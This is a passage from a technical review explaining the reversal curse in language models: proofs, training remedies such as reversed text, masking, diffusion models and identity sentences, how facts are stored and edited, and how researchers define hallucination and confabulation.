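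Zhu and colleagues then trained 24-layer transformers to see whether depth changed the result. The models saw 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, the average probability of the right answer to the 60 reverse questions stayed at or below chance. They also gave the model one name at a time and recorded the logit of its partner, which was large in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. They describe these logits as the model's weights, but in a 24-layer network a logit is the output of the whole computation. The measurement therefore confirms the failure but doesn't show which weights cause it.

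### Which words the model has to predict

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, located the cause in the choice of what the model predicts from what. The probability of a two-token text can be worked out in either order:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

The joint probability of A and B can be written as $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)$ or $p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$. These products are equal for true probabilities, but next-token training on texts where A comes first fits only the first product, and a model that fits it well can give any value to the second. A text of $D$ tokens can be factored in $D!$ orders, and ordinary training uses only one. Kitouni and colleagues call it the factorization curse when a model assigns a text different probabilities under different orders.

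This makes the problem broader than a failure of logic, because A and B need not be the same thing or stand in any particular relation. A model will have trouble retrieving what came earlier in its training text when prompted with what came later. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database that lists footballers' names before their positions and nationalities. A model could memorise it perfectly and still invent players when asked to list all those of a certain nationality.

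Adding a copy of the training text reversed token by token does not fix the problem. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on pairs of two-token keys and values, along with some example questions, and tested them on the remaining questions. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key, and adding a reversed copy of every sequence changed neither result. For example, reversing a sentence that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother would teach the model to produce "Cruise Tom" after "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". But the question has "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in the normal order, and the answer has to begin with "Tom".

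Training on reversed text works if the reversal keeps each name intact, which requires identifying the names first. But in a task with one-way relations, such as "likes" or "is the parent of", models trained this way treated the relations as holding both ways. This made 44% of their answers wrong. Putting a marker around the reversed text removed these errors.

For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages. It then answered 21% of the direct questions and about 5% of the reverse ones. It had scored about 5% on the reverse questions at the start of fine-tuning too, so it seems to have learned almost nothing in that direction. Models trained to predict any part of a text from any other part did better, and on the key–value task they scored 100% both ways.

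Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the curse is "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective", but their equation supports only the weaker claim that success in one order does not guarantee success in the other. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had earlier attributed the curse only partly to the training objective. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give a more specific condition for answering reverse questions, based on several training methods: the model must be trained to predict the entity that came first in the fact. In the two-couple example, the model is never trained to predict either wife's name.

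### Sentences that carry no new fact

Training can meet that condition without stating the reverse fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that map a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The idea comes from work on two-step questions, where a model learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C, then must get from A to C. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studied such sentences for this task, and *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer needs them, because without them its vectors for A and B stay almost unrelated.

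The theorem of Ma and colleagues is about a model like the table for the two couples, except that the table is the product of two trained matrices, as in a real attention head. Many tables fit the training facts, and gradient descent's implicit bias is its tendency to find a particular kind. Here the bias is towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values) among those in which each right answer scores higher than every wrong one by a fixed margin. Tables built from a few repeated patterns have a small nuclear norm.

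Four numbers describe what such a table contains about each couple. Let $l$ be how strongly the wife's name favours her own husband over other husbands, and $g$ how strongly the husband's name favours his own wife over other wives. Let $f$ and $m$ be how strongly the wife's name and the husband's name each favour themselves. With $N$ couples, most of the nuclear norm comes from $N-1$ copies of

$$\sqrt{f^2 + g^2 + l^2 + m^2 + 2\,|fm - gl|}$$

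Training on the marriages alone requires $l$ to be at least 1 but does not constrain the others. With $l = 1$ and $f = m = 0$, the expression simplifies to $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g$ is zero. Given a husband's name, the model then scores every wife equally, so it shows the reversal curse.

The sentences about names also force $f$ and $m$ to be at least 1. If all three are 1, the expression is about 2.24 when $g = 0$ and 2 when $g = 1$. The table that stores the reverse fact now has the smaller norm, so gradient descent moves towards it even though no sentence contained the fact. Ma and colleagues prove that the right wife then scores higher than every other name. When they trained such a model on ten couples, its weights matched the predicted table and it answered all the reverse questions correctly.

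The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that attention gives the name and the relation equal weight throughout training, and that every name has a one-hot vector. It also assumes that the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the one for "husband", that the vector for "name" is zero, and that the minimisation problem has only one solution.

Whether a one-layer model can escape the curse in this way also depends on whether its weights are arranged in one matrix or two. In the single table for Alice and Bob, a sentence such as "The name of Bob is Bob" would raise the Bob entry in Bob's row and lower all the others equally, so the entries for the two wives would still be equal.

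### What happened in Llama

Ma and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. They randomly paired real first names to form 100 couples and, in a separate test, 100 parent–child pairs. For each couple, the training text stated the marriage six times in the form "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". Fine-tuning on these statements alone left accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" at about 0%. When the training text also included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", accuracy rose to about 50%. The parent–child test showed a similar rise, also to about 50%.

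The model can learn that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" refer to the same person, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. To infer that Bob's wife is Alice, it then has to apply the second fact to Bob. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model has to combine facts from separate training texts.

Llama never learned to answer the reverse questions from the plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", although the theorem treats the two forms as equivalent because both lead to the same minimisation problem. Instead, in about 60% of cases it copied the name in the question, saying that Bob's wife was Bob. Llama also learned this shortcut from the other form. Copying rose to nearly 100% within a few training steps, fell to about 10% by step 200, and then slowly increased again. Ma and colleagues think that competition from the shortcut explains why accuracy stopped at around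 50%.

Accuracy reached nearly 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names, such as "Catalina". The one-token names were all numbers, such as "34", so part of the difference may come from the kind of name rather than its length.

The 50% figure seems to reflect favourable training conditions. The researchers searched for the best step size and the best strength of weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. They also put all the sentences about each couple in the same training step, whereas in ordinary training text these sentences would be scattered among billions of others.

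"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" adds no information as long as a man has only one wife. "The child of Tom's parent is Tom" doesn't necessarily hold, because Tom may have a sister. It does hold in the artificial data, where each parent has a single child.

### Going out and coming back

A linear model also shows what ordinary training leaves undetermined. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) uses a model that represents each person or place $s$ by a vector $x_s$ and each relation $a$ by a matrix $M_a$. The model multiplies the two, then uses a matrix $U$ to convert the result into scores. To answer "Who is Alice's husband?", it computes $U M_{\text{husband}}\, x_{\text{Alice}}$.

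The reverse answer would follow from two conditions. The vector $M_{\text{husband}}\, x_{\text{Alice}}$, which the model uses to output "Bob", would have to equal $x_{\text{Bob}}$, the vector it uses when it reads "Bob". And the matrix for "wife" would have to undo the matrix for "husband", so that

$$M_{\text{wife}}\, x_{\text{Bob}} = M_{\text{wife}}\, M_{\text{husband}}\, x_{\text{Alice}} = x_{\text{Alice}}$$

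Next-token training requires neither condition. Replacing every relation matrix $M_a$ with $G M_a$ and the output matrix $U$ with $U G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, leaves all the predictions that the loss measures unchanged. But it breaks the link between Bob as an output and Bob as an input. Since the loss is the same with or without this link, training does not favor creating it.

To test this, Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with two actions that undo each other. They left 10% of one action's results out of the training data, but a model could have worked these out from the other action. Transformers that saw every intermediate state during training got less than 1% of the missing results right. Making the models larger, adding states and training for longer did not help.

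Accuracy rose to at least 93% when the researchers hid the intermediate states, so that the model saw only a starting point and two actions and had to predict where they led. Going out by one action and back by the other always leads to the starting point, which pushes the two matrices towards becoming inverses of each other. None of the training paths used a missing result, whereas Ma and colleagues gave Llama the round trip for the same couples they later tested.

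The same method partly works in language models with ordinary next-token prediction. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on facts about some 500 people from Wikidata with their names changed. One version of the text named everybody, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". For successor and predecessor relations, models trained on the second version got 45% of the missing reverse facts right on average, compared with about 1% for the first version. The models had to choose among the names in the data, and each had only one training run.

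Neither version worked for parents and children. Parents in Wikidata have 2.5 children on average, so going from a child to a parent and back often leads to a sibling. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, a small transformer trained with hidden intermediate states scored 99%. Giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child reduced accuracy to 63%, and when the chance was 75% or more, accuracy was 3% or less. This is a serious limitation because many relations people ask about are not one-to-one.

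### How far the theorems explain a large model

A one-layer model can do much better than Zhu and colleagues' result might suggest. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers on facts in which each entity had its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. For some entities, they included every fact in both directions. For the rest, they included only one direction of each fact, chosen at random, and tested the models on the other.

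Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. One-layer models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, and deeper ones did about as well. These are the best scores from a very long training run, but they are far above chance.

The likely reason is a difference in the data. The proof by Zhu and colleagues is correct, but it describes facts that stand alone. Each entity has a single partner, so a model that sees a fact in only one direction is never trained to predict the entity it reads. In Wang and Sun's data, each entity took part in six kinds of relation, each in a random direction. Nearly all entities therefore appeared both as something to read and as something to predict, and training could connect the two roles.

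Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name of two tokens, in which other entities shared the first or the last token. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0.0%, whatever the depth of the model. They suggest two causes. One is that the model represents a person differently when it reads the name and when it is about to produce it, which is the same broken link as in the linear model. The other is interference between people with similar names. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the activations that produce them, a training step with step size $\eta$ changes the first vector by

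$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^\top \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The second term is the error for the other person. It grows with the overlap $\alpha^\top\beta$, which depends partly on how similar the two names are.

Both suggestions have experimental support. When Wang and Sun changed the model to predict the vector for the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, it could answer reverse questions again. It did worse when more entities shared a token, and worse still when the model was deeper. Together with the Llama results for short and long names, this suggests that proofs about one-token names leave out much of what makes the problem hard in practice.

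The gradient argument is the part of the theory that carries over best to large models, because it concerns the loss and does not depend on the number of layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* supports it in pretrained models, which apparently learned nothing about a relation from sentences that stated it in the wrong order.

A large model has no weights that belong to Bob alone, so the idea of an untouched row does not apply to it. At most, we can say that training on a sentence about Alice's husband does not change the weights in a way that leads the model from Bob to Alice. The theorems explain why training makes the error likely, but they are not a mechanistic explanation because they do not identify the components where this happens. At least one of their predictions also failed in a real model, since the plain form of the added sentences should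 have worked in Llama but did not.

### Whether the curse is a fundamental limit

A transformer can store a fact in both directions when it is trained on both orders. The results from Llama, from Wikidata and from Wang and Sun's one-layer models show that next-token prediction can also produce the second direction from text that contains only the first, so it is too strong to call the failure inherent to the objective.

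*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the training objective alone does not determine whether a model learns the reverse of a fact. The researchers trained transformers of 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the text stated every relation. For the other half, it omitted the father and mother relations, which the model could infer from the son, daughter, husband and wife relations. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those with little weight decay failed on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models got nearly all of the missing facts right while others still showed the reversal curse, and the outcome at the same setting could depend on the random seed.

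Next-token prediction neither favours nor rules out learning the reverse of a fact, so models that fit the training text equally well can differ completely on the reverse questions. Whether a model learns the reverse depends on other things, such as weight decay, the wording of the text, and how many other facts mention the same names.

Kim and colleagues' data made the reverse direction unusually easy to learn. Family members shared a surname, which narrowed each question to a few candidates, and everyone appeared in both questions and answers. The other successes also used artificial or specially worded text. When an isolated fact appears in the training data in only one order, as in the celebrity experiments, ordinary next-token training still fails by default to teach the reverse.

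## How facts are stored when a model can answer in both directions

Some training methods produce models that can answer both direct and reverse questions. Such a model might store the link between Tom Cruise and his mother once, using the same parameters to get from either name to the other. Or it might store the link twice, using one set of parameters to get from son to mother and another to get from mother to son, like the two halves of a French–English dictionary.

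A model that stores a fact once and a model that stores it separately for each direction would give the same answers, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The difference matters when someone corrects the fact. Changing a single shared entry would correct both answers, while changing one of two separate entries leaves the other answer wrong.

### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to show the model its training text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a reversed copy of every passage. The model still predicts from left to right and learns the reversed text much as it would a second language. The simplest method reverses the order of all the words, including those within names. A second method detects names and keeps the words within each one in their normal order. A third cuts the passage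 at random into short segments and reverses the order of the segments, without having to detect names.

The first test of these methods used made-up names built from code words. Ordinary training scored 0% on reverse questions. Reversing the training text word by word scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact scored 100% at every name length. Reversing the order of random segments also scored 100%, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

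The third method also worked on the invented celebrities used in earlier tests of the reversal curse. It raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy on reverse questions from 0% to 99.0% for facts with the name first, and from 4.0% to 70.0% for facts with the description first, where the model has to produce the whole description.

The gains were smaller when the researchers used reversed text in pretraining. They gave a model with 1.4 billion parameters ten tries to name a child of a real celebrity's parent. It succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for one trained on ordinary text with the same computing power. The model trained with reversed text scored 1.8 points lower on average on standard benchmarks, partly because it had seen only half as much distinct text.

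A further test of how these models store facts used the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's study, in which the name always comes first. After training on reversed copies that kept names intact, the model gave the right full name 99.0% of the time when the question listed all six facts about the person. Given only the birth date, it scored 0.0%, although reversed training had not made it worse at giving the birth date from the name. The model apparently learned to produce the name only from the whole set of facts, which all come before the name in a reversed biography. If it had stored each fact as a single entry that it could look up from either end, it would have got at least some of the names right when given the birth date.

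The same model scored 0.3% when the question asked only for the last name. A model trained on word-by-word reversals scored 99.3% on last names and 0.0% on full names. What each model learned in reverse depended on the order in which it had practised writing the name. This looks more like a second stored entry for the fact than a new way to use the first.

### Filling in hidden words

Other methods keep the text in its normal order and change which words the model has to predict. In masked language modelling, the model predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. If "Alice" is hidden in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model has to predict "Alice" from text that includes "Bob", which it never has to do in next-token training on that sentence.

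*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* tested the effect with GLM, a model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on name-first facts about the invented celebrities. When trained on next-token prediction, both scored 0% on reverse questions. When trained to fill in blanks, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter version scored 74%.

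The researchers then adapted the method to Llama, whose attention normally covers only earlier words. Extending attention to later words would have introduced relative positions that were absent from its training, so they treated a word three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. Accuracy on reverse questions rose by about 70 points. The model used ordinary left-to-right attention during the test, so the improvement must have been in its parameters.

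Diffusion language models generate text from a row of masked tokens, filling them in over several steps and in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on parent–child pairs presented in one order. LLaDA answered 44% to 48% of the reverse questions correctly and Dream 50% to 54%, depending on the training order. None of the three next-token models trained on the same data got above 16%. On another set of facts, LLaDA scored 81.5% and Dream 35.0%, while the next-token models stayed below 3%.

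### Why diffusion models do better

Jeon and colleagues point out that masking alone does not explain these results. Training on "___'s husband is Bob" teaches the model to fill a blank before "Bob", but in the reverse question, "Bob's wife is ___", the blank comes after "Bob". Something the model learns from the first arrangement must therefore carry over to the second.

They explain how this can happen in a one-layer model. The score of "Alice" at blank position $i$, when "Bob" stands at position $j$, includes the term

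$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention the blank pays to "Bob", and $Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$ is how strongly "Bob" counts as evidence for "Alice". In most current models, position affects the attention weight but not $Y$. Filling the blank before "Bob" therefore raises a number that the reverse question also uses. This helps only if the blank in the reverse question pays attention to "Bob" too. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, but the proof rests on statistical assumptions that they have not shown to hold in practical models.

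Their best evidence comes from changing how one-layer models represent position. They trained the models on pairs of letters, always in the same order, in sequences of 10 or 20 tokens. When position was part of each token's vector, so that $Y$ depended on where the token stood, accuracy in the reverse order was 11.5% with 10 tokens and 27.8% with 20. The rotary method, which most current models use, puts position only into the attention scores and gave 43.1% and 55.7%. ALiBi, which only adds a distance term to those scores, gave over 99% at both lengths.

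This model shares evidence between positions, but it stores the two directions of a fact separately. It uses $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$ to get from Alice to Bob and a different number to get from Bob to Alice. Masking trains both numbers because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other. The directions are also stored separately in the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, where each has its own block in a table and the added sentences about names fill the block that ordinary training leaves at zero.

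### Why they still fail at times

In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer "A's parent is whom?" The model was right 92.0% of the time when asked "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7% for "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% for "Whose parent is B?"

Scores here depend on a question's wording as well as its direction. "Whose child is A?" asks for the parent, which is the trained direction, but the model scored only 24.5% on it. The two effects are easier to separate in a second dataset, on companies and their chief executives, where the score was still 77.8% on a reworded direct question but about 0.3% on each of the two reverse questions.

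He and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that a diffusion model can fill in the parts of a name at different steps, so the parts may not fit together. LLaDA, for example, wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn, and errors of this kind made up 27% of the total. The second is that the training text mostly presents facts in one order, and the third is that it rarely states how a relation such as "parent" connects to its inverse. Their remedy hides whole names at once and adds reversed facts and sentences about inverse relations. It raised the score for "Who is B's child?" by only three points, to 49.8%, even though the added text stated the reverse of 200 of the tested facts.

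The question-answering training may also have contributed. In that stage the software hid only the answers, so the model was trained to name parents for 50 passes through the data and never to name a child.

### Evidence for two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to answer reverse questions. They used two training methods, masked language modelling and masked fine-tuning. In masked fine-tuning, a next-token model is given a copy of a sentence with blanks, followed by the full sentence, and is trained only on the full sentence. For example, the model might be given "___'s husband is Bob" and have to write "Alice's husband is Bob", which makes it predict "Alice" after seeing "Bob".

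The training text gave many facts in both orders, to show that the relations were reversible, but gave the test facts in only one order. The simplest dataset had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, with three tokens per fact. Another contained nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a third used the invented celebrities. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on reverse questions. The table shows the results of the other methods, and of training in which the researchers never hid the entity that came first in the fact.

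| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't fairly compare the methods in the lower two rows, because the researchers used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, for one method and Gemma-3 4B for the other. The last column is more informative, because it covers runs in which the model still saw both names in every sentence but never had to predict the first one. In those runs, it learned nothing it could use to answer a reverse question.

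Prediction mattered even in the trained direction. In another run, the researchers sometimes hid the first entity or the relation but never the second entity. The model scored 0% when it had to complete the training sentence with the second entity, even though it had read that entity at every training step.

The successful models had learned more than a loose association between two names. They never completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp", which would have reversed the meaning of the training sentence.

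To find out how the models stored the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations in the MLP layers at the point where the model produces its answer. They measured the angle between the vectors for a direct question and its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. If both questions drew on one shared representation, their vectors should have been closer than those of unrelated facts. The vectors were far apart with both methods, and with masked language modelling the reverse of a fact looked much like an unrelated fact.

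Two distant vectors could still be related in a regular way, so the researchers also subtracted one from the other. If the model had a standard way of reversing a fact, these differences should have something in common. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish them from the differences between two separate facts. For masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mostly failed to distinguish them from two facts about the same first entity. The researchers conclude that, with both methods, the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

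This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The two questions contain different words and have different answers, so their vectors would differ somewhat even if the model used the same parameters for both. As the researchers acknowledge, a linear probe cannot rule out a nonlinear link. It could also miss some linear links. For example, if reversing a fact rotated its vector, the difference would point in a different direction for each fact, and the probe might find no common pattern. The researchers also read the activations without intervening on them, so the measurements don't show what the model uses to answer.

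### One person with two representations

Wang and Sun trace the reversal curse to how a model represents people and things, rather than to how it represents whole facts. They see it as a case of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain combines scattered information into one concept. Someone who reads about Paris as an Olympic host and as the centre of the French Revolution knows that both passages concern the same city. A transformer uses its lower layers to represent a person mentioned in its input and its upper layers to represent a person it is about to name. Wang and Sun use "inconsistency" for the failure to connect these two representations and "entanglement" for interference between the representations of people with similar names.

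Wang and Sun's standard transformers could reverse facts when each entity had its own vector, but not when entities had two-token names. The single-vector result conflicts with that of Coda-Forno and colleagues, who also used a single token for each entity but report a near-zero score for next-token training on three-token facts. Wang and Sun used at least four times as many entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best result reached during training. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests them.

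To fix the inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. One module turns each name into a vector. A second module takes the vectors for "Alice" and "husband" and predicts another vector. Training pushes this prediction towards the first module's vector for "Bob" and away from its vectors for other entities. Bob therefore has the same representation whether the model reads his name or gives it as an answer.

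With one layer in each module, the model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.864 on reverse questions. This score fell as the modules got deeper, reaching 0.230 with 3 layers in the first and 18 in the second. In these tests, ten entities shared each first or last name. With twenty entities per name, some of the deeper models scored nearly zero. Both trends fit the idea of entanglement, because overlap between names can distort the vectors further at every layer.

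Making the layers wider helped only a little. A memory layer, which is very wide but activates only a few units at a time, helped much more because it gives each name nearly its own slot. It had about as many parameters as the widened layers, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, which suggests that reducing entanglement helps only after the inconsistency is resolved.

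The improved model could also build on facts it had inferred. After training on "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", it had to give the value of Z, which had appeared only as the result of a sum. It reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718 on such questions, while standard transformers failed.

Masked training teaches the model to produce Alice when given Bob. The JEPA model was never trained to do this for the test facts, so it must have inferred the answer from the forward fact and the general pattern. The rule that a model must predict the first entity therefore seems to hold for masking methods but not for every design. However, Wang and Sun built the solution in by hand, since they had to specify where in the network each entity's vector would be. They also did not examine whether the model stores a fact once or twice. A model could have one consistent vector for each entity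 and still use separate parameters for each direction.

### Edits that work in one direction

Editing a stored fact is a more direct test, because if both answers come from a single entry, changing it should change both. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested nine editing methods on five language models. One edit makes a model state that Paris is the capital of England. The model should then answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. After editing with AlphaEdit, an advanced method, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the edited direction and 0.88% in reverse. When the new fact was put in the prompt instead, with the parameters unchanged, the model recalled 51.78% in reverse.

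The test is hard to pass because Xu and colleagues kept only cases where the model already gave the old reverse answer, here London. The edit concerns Paris and does not remove the model's stored information about London, so even a model with a single entry per fact might still answer "London". But the edit should at least make "Paris" more likely than before, and with most of the methods it did not.

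Diffusion models are a better place to look for shared entries because they can answer many reverse questions after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) first traced how these models look up a fact. In LLaDA, unlike in next-token models, the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the vector of whichever entity is visible, and the next eight MLP layers retrieve the fact from that combined vector. When the researchers hid the subject and then restored these components, the answer regained 94% of its lost probability. The process was the same when the object was visible and the subject hidden, except that the lookup started from the object's vector.

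Their editing results fit this picture. The scores below show how often the model favoured the new answer to a reverse question.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse, one version of the sentence | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, several partly hidden versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly a question activates an edit, on a scale where 1 is the activation produced by the vector they wrote the edit for. In LLaDA, reverse questions activated a forward edit at only 0.08, but activation rose to 0.56 after the researchers added a reverse edit. Forward edits still improved answers to yes/no versions of the reverse questions, by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream. Those versions name both entities, so the model may be able to check the fact in the forward direction.

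This is the strongest evidence for two entries, because it comes from intervention. But it applies most clearly to facts inserted by model editing. Editing methods attach a new value to one particular vector, so they may create a one-way entry even in a model that stores facts differently when it learns them from text.

Kim and colleagues found a case where edits did carry over. Some of the small transformers they trained on invented families had learned to answer reverse questions that the training text never covered. They compared one of these with a model that had failed, using probes for several kinds of structure. The best match in the successful model was a bilinear one, which scores a possible fact as

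$$s^\top M_r\, o$$

where $s$ and $o$ are the vectors for two people and $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation. Since $s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$, the same matrix also works in the other direction once its rows and columns are swapped. The probe for this structure was over 95% accurate in the middle layers of the successful model. In the other model it stayed low, often near the chance level of one in three. The researchers also report that swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave one that worked for "wife".

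Editing a fact in a model with this structure also changed its reverse and other related facts. In models without the structure, the edit changed only the fact itself. This is what would happen if a fact and its reverse shared a single stored entry, though these models had learned from unusually regular data.

### What would decide between the accounts

The results so far allow for both kinds of storage, depending on how a model was trained. Removing a fact would test this better than adding one, because removal acts on what the model learned from text. Researchers could take a model that answers both questions about a fact and disable the components that produce the direct answer. They would have to check that the model could still recall other facts, since the same components help with many of them. If the reverse answer disappeared too, the two answers would share an entry; otherwise,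 the model would have another route to the reverse answer.

A similar experiment could find a link that a linear probe might miss. Researchers could train a small network on some facts to convert the vector for a direct question into the vector for its reverse, then test it on other facts. They would patch the converted vector into the model and check whether the model produces the right name. Success on the new facts would mean that the two directions are systematically connected, even if their vectors are far apart.

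Wang and Sun's JEPA model would be particularly useful for testing edits, because it represents each person with the same vector as subject and as object. If changing Alice's husband from Bob to Dan also changed the answer to "Who is Dan's wife?", consistent representations of people might be enough for one stored fact to serve both directions. If the second answer stayed the same, the model would be storing each marriage twice.

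## What counts as a hallucination

A model that has stored a fact in only one direction can answer the reverse question by saying that it does not know or by naming somebody. If it confidently names the wrong person, the reversal curse has led to a hallucination.

Hallucinations include unsupported answers as well as false ones. An answer is unsupported if neither the prompt nor anything the model learned in training gives good grounds for it. This definition is broad, and researchers disagree about how much the word should cover.

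### How the word widened

Early research on hallucination usually studied models that had a source text to follow, such as an article to summarise. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) cites a common definition that fits such tasks: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". OATML, their research group at Oxford, complains in a blog post of the same title (2024) that the word now includes "almost every kind of being wrong".

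Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the input. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the input neither supports nor refutes, such as one about the extinction of an invented "Parisian Tiger".

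That second definition is not much use for a chatbot, since most questions come with no source text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how a benchmark called HalluLens changed it, defining an extrinsic hallucination as a response that has no support in the training text the model should have encountered. A wrong answer about Tom Cruise's mother is extrinsic in this sense.

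A true statement can also be a hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document in the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The date is right, but it contradicts the document the model was supposed to use. Some researchers therefore distinguish hallucination from factuality, which is about whether a claim matches the world.

### Confabulation

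Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" more narrowly than "hallucination", to mean a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it. For example, a model given the same prompt each time, asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, might sometimes correctly answer "KRAS G12C" and sometimes incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D".

This definition makes confabulation measurable. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, which a language model judges by checking whether each answer implies the other. In the simpler version of their method, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the semantic entropy is

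$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If ten answers have the same meaning, their entropy is 0, even if the model words them differently. If six are "G12C" and four are "G12D", the entropy is 0.67, and if all ten contradict each other, it is 2.30.

The researchers tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models from 2023. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 50% for guessing. The grouping sometimes causes false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

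Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then zero. A low value therefore does not guarantee that an answer is true. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

Other researchers define confabulation by its cause. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to inconsistent answers. The two definitions don't always cover the same cases. A model with no stored information about a person might give the same common surname every time, while a model that has stored a fact might still alternate between two answers.

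### Falsehoods, lies and flattery

If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, a model trained on them may repeat it too. The false answer fits the broad definition of hallucination, but Farquhar and colleagues do not count it as confabulation because the model gives it consistently. The distinction matters for explaining the error, since the model may have recalled exactly what it learned, in which case the fault lies in the training text rather than in how the model recalls it.

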